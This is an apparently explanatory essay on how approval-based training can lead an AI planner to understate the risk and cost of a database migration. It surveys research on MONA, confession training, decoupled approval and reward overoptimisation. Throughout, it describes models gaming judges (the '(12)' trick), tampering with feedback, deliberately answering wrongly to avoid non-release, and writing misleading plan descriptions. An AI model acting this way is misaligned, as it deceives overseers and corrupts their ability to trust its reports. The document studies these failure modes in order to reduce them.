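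Simulation could do better, because a simulator can run the same migration many times. In 50 simulated runs, a manager would see about five outages if the risk was 10% and about one if it was 2%. However, the simulator would have to account for the untested backup and produce outages at the right rate, and a developer with such a simulator would already have a good estimate of the true risk. The simulator also couldn't rely on the plan description, or the planner could influence the results by what it wrote. Liang and colleagues make the same point about their chatbot, and add that complicated processes with many stages may need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

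### Results that only look good

Later approval also brings back multi-step reward hacking, the problem MONA was designed to avoid. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced advance approval with approval based on simulated outcomes, which they produced by having a separate, fixed model finish the task. The reward hacking returned even though the agent still trained on one step at a time, because the agent learned to influence what the other model did.

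A company therefore can't rule out the problem by having its own engineers carry out the plan, because they follow the planner's instructions, which can affect what the manager later sees. If the manager rates the migration at the end of the month, the plan could schedule the riskiest work for the following month. If the rating depends on the hours in the timesheets, the plan could skip the rehearsal or leave the report conversion to the finance department. Each choice could have an innocent explanation, and later approval would reward it whether or not the planner meant to mislead anyone.

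Heath suggests a similar case in finance. A trading system can make small, steady gains while building up its exposure to a rare but enormous loss. Anyone who judged it by its results would approve of it for years.

The findings on MONA and RLHS are compatible. Liang and colleagues' chatbot could describe the televisions but not change them, so it could gain only by describing them more accurately. Planners, however, influence what happens as well as what the manager expects.

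Farquhar and colleagues discuss the earlier version of RLHS and classify the flattery it addresses as single-step reward hacking. They argue that for future superhuman systems it would be safer to keep advance approval and deal with single-step hacking in other ways. They roughly rank kinds of approval by safety. The safest is the overseer's own prediction of whether an action would help them finish the task. Approval based on simulated outcomes ranks lower, and approval based on real outcomes ranks last because it turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

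But they don't recommend MONA for current systems. They think developers can usually still notice and correct reward hacking, and that better monitoring should come first. The case for using hindsight therefore seems fairly strong for a planner that proposes routine work, at least for costs that somebody other than the planner records. It weakens as planners become better at influencing the records, or as mistakes become harder to undo.

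The company could also judge different parts of the plan at different times. It could compare the stated hours with the timesheets after the migration, and have the manager judge any step that affects the monitoring or the records before it is carried out. The stated risk of an outage would still be hard to check, because the manager can't verify it beforehand, and a smooth migration, which is the usual outcome, is little evidence that the estimate was accurate.

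## Separating the reward for the estimate from the reward for approval

Even if nobody can verify the stated risk of an outage, developers can decide whether the planner gains by lowering it. They can keep approval verdicts out of training, have another model write the estimates, reward the estimates separately, or give one reward for the whole plan description. These options are listed from the most separation between estimate and approval to the least.

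### Planners that never learn from verdicts

A planner that never trains on reviewers' verdicts gets no reward for a low estimate, although its estimates may still be too low for other reasons. The company gives up whatever the planner could have learned about good plans from those verdicts, which may be a lot if the reviewers are experts.

Even with separate rewards, approval can still select for low risk estimates. If the planner can rewrite a rejected description without limit, the manager will tend to approve a draft whose stated risk happened to come out low. The company could limit this by showing the manager the estimates from every draft.

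### A separate model for the estimates

The company could have the planner write the steps and reasons, and have a second model, the estimator, write the risk and cost estimates. If approval never affects the estimator's training, the estimator isn't rewarded for low figures. It shouldn't be a copy of the trained planner, since a copy would have the same tendency to understate risk and cost.

The planner still gains when the estimator's figure is low, because the manager sees that figure before giving a verdict. Training will therefore favour plan descriptions that produce low estimates. If the estimator reads only the planner's account and that account leaves out the untested backup, the estimate will leave it out too. Kaddour and colleagues' agent became much more confident after reading a plausible but faulty fix, which shows how much an account can change an estimate.

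The estimator needs its own access to the database and the backup records. It could also estimate the risk from the task alone, then again after reading the plan. If the second estimate were much lower, the manager would know which part of the plan to examine, though a good plan would also lower the estimate.

### Separate rewards for one model

A company may prefer to have the planner write the estimate, because the planner has more information about why it chose each step. Developers can then score the plan and the estimate separately and use each score to adjust only the text it applies to.

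The migration model shows why this matters. Suppose a judge adds a bonus h to the reward whenever it accepts the estimate as honest. It always accepts a true estimate, but it also accepts a false claim of zero risk half the time. An honest description wins approval 60% of the time and one that claims zero risk always wins it. The expected rewards are:

| | Honest estimate | Claim of zero risk | Honesty pays if |
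|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 0.6 + h | 1 + 0.5h | h is above 0.8 |
| Separate reward for the estimate | h | 0.5h | h is above 0 |

When the estimate and approval share a reward, the bonus for an honest estimate has to outweigh the extra approvals the planner would get by understating risk or cost. Separating the rewards means that even a small bonus and a mediocre judge are enough to encourage honesty, as long as the judge accepts honest estimates more often than false ones. A judge that accepts an estimate of 2% as readily as one of 10% gives the planner no incentive either way.

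Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, rewarded a model separately for its answers to mathematics problems and for how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.435 to 0.128, and accuracy improved as much as it did with ordinary training.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of separate rewards that doesn't require known right answers. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a user, a system message prompted it to write a confession, a report of which instructions the answer should have followed, whether it had followed each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

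A separate reward model scored only the confession, and only for honesty. The confession's score never changed the reward for the answer. A model that cheated and admitted it therefore kept whatever it had earned by cheating and also earned the reward for an honest confession.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions and invented facts. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess was 4.4%. That is a percentage of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of failures that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model had failed half the time, for example, that share would have been 8.8%.

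One experiment used a judge that the model could fool. The model had to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but the confessions became more accurate during training. By the end, the model confessed to nearly all its failures.

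Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* by comparing how hard each reward is to earn. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, cheating earns more. When the model then has to confess, lying might again fool the judge half the time, but the model can easily show exactly how it cheated, and the judge can easily check it. If the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time, confessing earns more than lying.

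This reasoning applies better to known problems in a plan description than to probability estimates. "Nobody has ever restored this backup" and "The risk of an outage is 10%" are both easy to write. The judge can easily check the first, but can't check the second any better than the manager can. A planner trained to confess would probably leave out fewer known problems, but its probabilities might not improve.

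### Where confessions fail

Most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. A planner that has come to believe its own low estimates would have nothing to confess. This seems possible, because Wei and colleagues' prosecutor models accepted more of their own fabrications as true later in training.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say so plainly instead of saying it was unsure. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, where the model had a reason to answer questions wrongly on purpose because it had read that its developers wouldn't release it if it scored above 50%. It often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain why. A planner might similarly admit that the backup is untested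 without adding that this makes an outage more likely.

They also warn that a model may answer people's questions honestly but leave out what people "did not know to ask" about. If the company's confession form covers only engineer-hours, the model can still omit the finance department's 150 hours.

The tests also gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answer, but little reason to lie about it in the confession that followed. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before this training, and its developers found no deliberate omissions when they reviewed its earlier errors. The improvement may therefore reflect more thorough confessions as much as more honest ones.

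A planner would be under more pressure, because the company wants to read the confession before it approves the plan. If the company then trains the planner on that verdict, the planner loses approvals for what it admits, and the two rewards are no longer separate. To keep them separate, the company would need one reviewer who gives training verdicts without seeing the confession, and another who reads it and decides whether the migration goes ahead. It would also have to keep the second reviewer's verdicts out of later training data.

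### Spillover between outputs

Even with separate rewards, the same parameters produce the plan and the estimate, so approval training on the plan can also change the estimate. A planner that learns to describe risky steps as routine may also start to rate them as routine, even though it was never rewarded for a low estimate.

Researchers at Anthropic have seen this kind of spillover. They trained a model to answer honestly inside a marked block of text, and in some runs trained it to lie about the same questions outside the block. The model still lied inside the block about information it had learned to lie about elsewhere. Training the whole assistant to be more honest worked at least as well as any attempt to create a protected block.

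Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that training on beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour in areas the training hadn't covered, so a planner rewarded for honest estimates might also write franker reasons. It is an open question whether that effect would outweigh the incentive from the approval reward.

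*Split Personality Training* (2026) keeps the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter can't change that answer. But the reporter runs on top of the main model's parameters, so approval training that changes those parameters can still change its reports.

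Developers therefore have to choose between an estimator that shares the planner's parameters and a separate one that the planner's training can't directly alter. Barak and colleagues count shared parameters as an advantage, because a model writing a confession can draw on the internal processing behind its own answer, which a separate estimator can't access.

### What decoupled approval protects

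An earlier method, decoupled approval, instead separates the action an agent takes from the action a supervisor rates. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* to address agents that interfere with their own feedback, for example by altering the record of their ratings. At each step, the agent picks two actions independently, using the same policy. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, and training uses only the rating.

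Suppose one of the planner's possible actions tampers with the rating system and adds 5 points to the next rating. The supervisor rates tampering at 0 and careful work at 1, and the planner currently tampers 20% of the time. In ordinary training, the planner receives 5 for tampering and 1 for careful work, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the supervisor rates an action chosen independently of the one the planner takes, so tampering adds an average of 1 point to the rating of either action. The average ratings are then 1 for tampering and 2 for careful work, so training favours careful work.

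Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The world stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tampered with the feedback in 78% of episodes. An agent trained on approval with one algorithm tampered in 18%, and decoupling reduced this to 6%, the same rate as for an agent trained on rewards it couldn't alter. With another algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

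The guarantee holds only if tampering affects every rating equally. Uesato and colleagues say that it fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise only their own ratings. An understated plan description is such an action, because it gets more approval than an honest description would, whichever plan the company carries out.

Decoupled approval assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate, but understating a plan's risk or cost makes that approval less accurate. Decoupled approval could stop a planner from learning to edit the supervisor's approval form, but not from learning to write a misleading description of its plan.

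### Developers who choose between planners

Developers can create some of the same pressure without an approval reward if they select planners by approval rate. Suppose a company builds ten planners in different ways, never trains them on verdicts, and keeps the one whose plans are approved most often. All ten are equally good at planning, but their average stated risk for the same migration varies around the true 10%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The company will tend to keep the planner that states the lowest risk, which will be about 3 points too low on average.

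If the planners also differ in ways that matter just as much for approval, such as the quality of their plans, the expected understatement falls to about 2 points. But it can build up again if the company bases its next ten planners on the one it kept.

Some AI developers choose which model updates to release partly by user approval. Before releasing a ChatGPT update, OpenAI tries it out on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. After an update made GPT-4o flatter users, the company said that concerns about honesty and personality could block a release even when these trials looked good.

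*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the general point that whatever helps a model get chosen will become more common, whether the model is chosen through reward or by a developer.

 

According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, this includes motives that merely correlate with being chosen, such as wanting developers to praise the AI.

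In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated repeated selection of this kind. Each simulated model held a set of beliefs, each with a test score and a true value. Models that tested well left more copies in the next generation. When test scores were unrelated to true value, harmful beliefs that tested well made up 25% of the original pool and about 35% of the beliefs in the final population. When test scores matched true value perfectly, no such beliefs remained. The simulation is highly simplified, but it produces the effect without any reward inside the models.

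Using a test to choose among finished models still usually exerts weaker pressure than training on that test. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 10% of training methods produce an aligned AI, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend. Aligned AIs pass a test 90% of the time and misaligned ones 10% of the time. If developers discard every AI that fails and try another method at random, half of those that pass will be aligned. If they instead train on the test, and a pass is easy to fake, the aligned share probably stays near 10%, because training teaches misaligned AIs to pass.

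Likewise, selecting among planners can only find slants they already have, while training can create new ones. Commenters on the argument objected that training methods may succeed or fail together, and the post acknowledges that real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. The more they do this, the more selection resembles training.

The example also suggests how to use a test for understatement. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught all the tampering by an agent it hadn't seen before. When they penalised an agent for setting it off, the agent learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes. They suggest using such a detector to decide whether to release a system. A company could likewise compare a planner's estimates before and after training and withhold the planner if the estimates had fallen, while keeping the test result out of the reward.

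### How hard training optimises

The same approval reward can slant a planner's estimates slightly or severely, depending on how strongly training optimizes for it. Suppose the planner's stated risk averages 10% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a reward model always gives the lowest figure the highest score. If the company generates several descriptions and keeps the top-scoring one, a method called best-of-n sampling, the chosen figure averages about 8% with four descriptions, 6.5% with sixteen and 3.5% with a thousand.

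In reinforcement learning, the number of training steps and the penalty for drift have a similar role. Researchers usually measure drift as KL divergence, which is zero when the trained model gives the same outputs as the starting model with the same probabilities. If only the average stated risk moves, lowering it by m points in this example produces a drift of m²/8. Each point adds 0.04 to the expected reward in the migration model, so without any checking the planner does best to choose the m that maximises:

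0.04m − βm²/8

The best understatement m is 0.16/β, so a penalty weight β of 0.04 allows an understatement of 4 points, and doubling the weight halves it to 2. The penalty reduces the understatement but never removes it. The penalty also covers the whole description, so changing one important number may use up very little of the drift that the developers allow.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* uses the drift penalty to support another safeguard, a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity and sends suspicious answers to a more reliable labeller. The researchers keep the detector out of the reward and rely partly on the penalty to stop the model from learning to evade detection.

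### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against them, and checked the results with the gold model.

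The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller reward model kept rising. With d as the square root of the drift, and a and b as constants that depend on the reward model, the gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-n sampling: d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. Drift is d², so a developer who allows four times the best amount of drift loses the entire gain.

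Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance, which would be a problem for a company with a few hundred verdicts on migrations. The drift penalty worked like stopping training early, in that it limited the model's drift but didn't improve the gold score at any given drift. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

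Removing the reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train directly on preferences. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in performance and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much drift a given amount of data can support. With M comparisons and a drift of K, the achievable improvement grows roughly as:

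√min(log M, K)

Once the drift K exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimisation brings no reliable gain. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore raises this limit by only about 2.3 units. Increasing the comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

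These curves show only part of the problem for a planner. The gold model stands in for the people giving the ratings, so a falling gold score means that the reward model no longer predicts what they would approve. A planner can begin to understate risk much earlier, while real managers are still approving more and more plans, so a developer who stopped at the peak of the gold curve could still end up with a planner that understates risk. More verdicts from managers who prefer low figures would make the reward model better at predicting that preference.

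### The setups compared

The ratings below are judgements about the pressure to understate risk and cost, assuming that the reviewer can't fully check the estimates.

| Setup | Pressure | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts affect neither training nor the choice of planner | Weak | Nothing favours a planner with low figures | Argument |
| No training on verdicts, but developers keep the planner with the most approvals | Moderate | Selection finds slants that already exist | Argument and a simplified simulation |
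| Separate estimator with its own access to the facts | Weak | The estimator gains nothing from approval and can find omissions | Argument |
| Separate estimator that reads only the planner's account | Moderate | The planner gains by leaving out risks | Argument, with some experimental support |
| One model, with separate rewards for plan and estimate | Moderate | A low figure earns nothing directly, but training on the plan can affect the estimate | Experiments on confessions and stated confidence; argument for plans |
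| One shared reward, with a penalty for false estimates | Moderate | The penalty must outweigh the extra approvals | Experiments on persuasion; argument for plans |
| One shared reward based on approval, with little optimisation | Moderate | Low figures pay, but the planner stays close to its starting point | Experiments on reward models; argument for plans |
| One shared reward based on approval, with heavy optimisation | Strong | Low figures pay, and training has time to find what wins approval | Experiments on answers and persuasion; argument for plans |
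| Decoupled approval with heavy optimisation | Strong | A misleading description still raises its own rating | Experiments on tampering; argument for descriptions |
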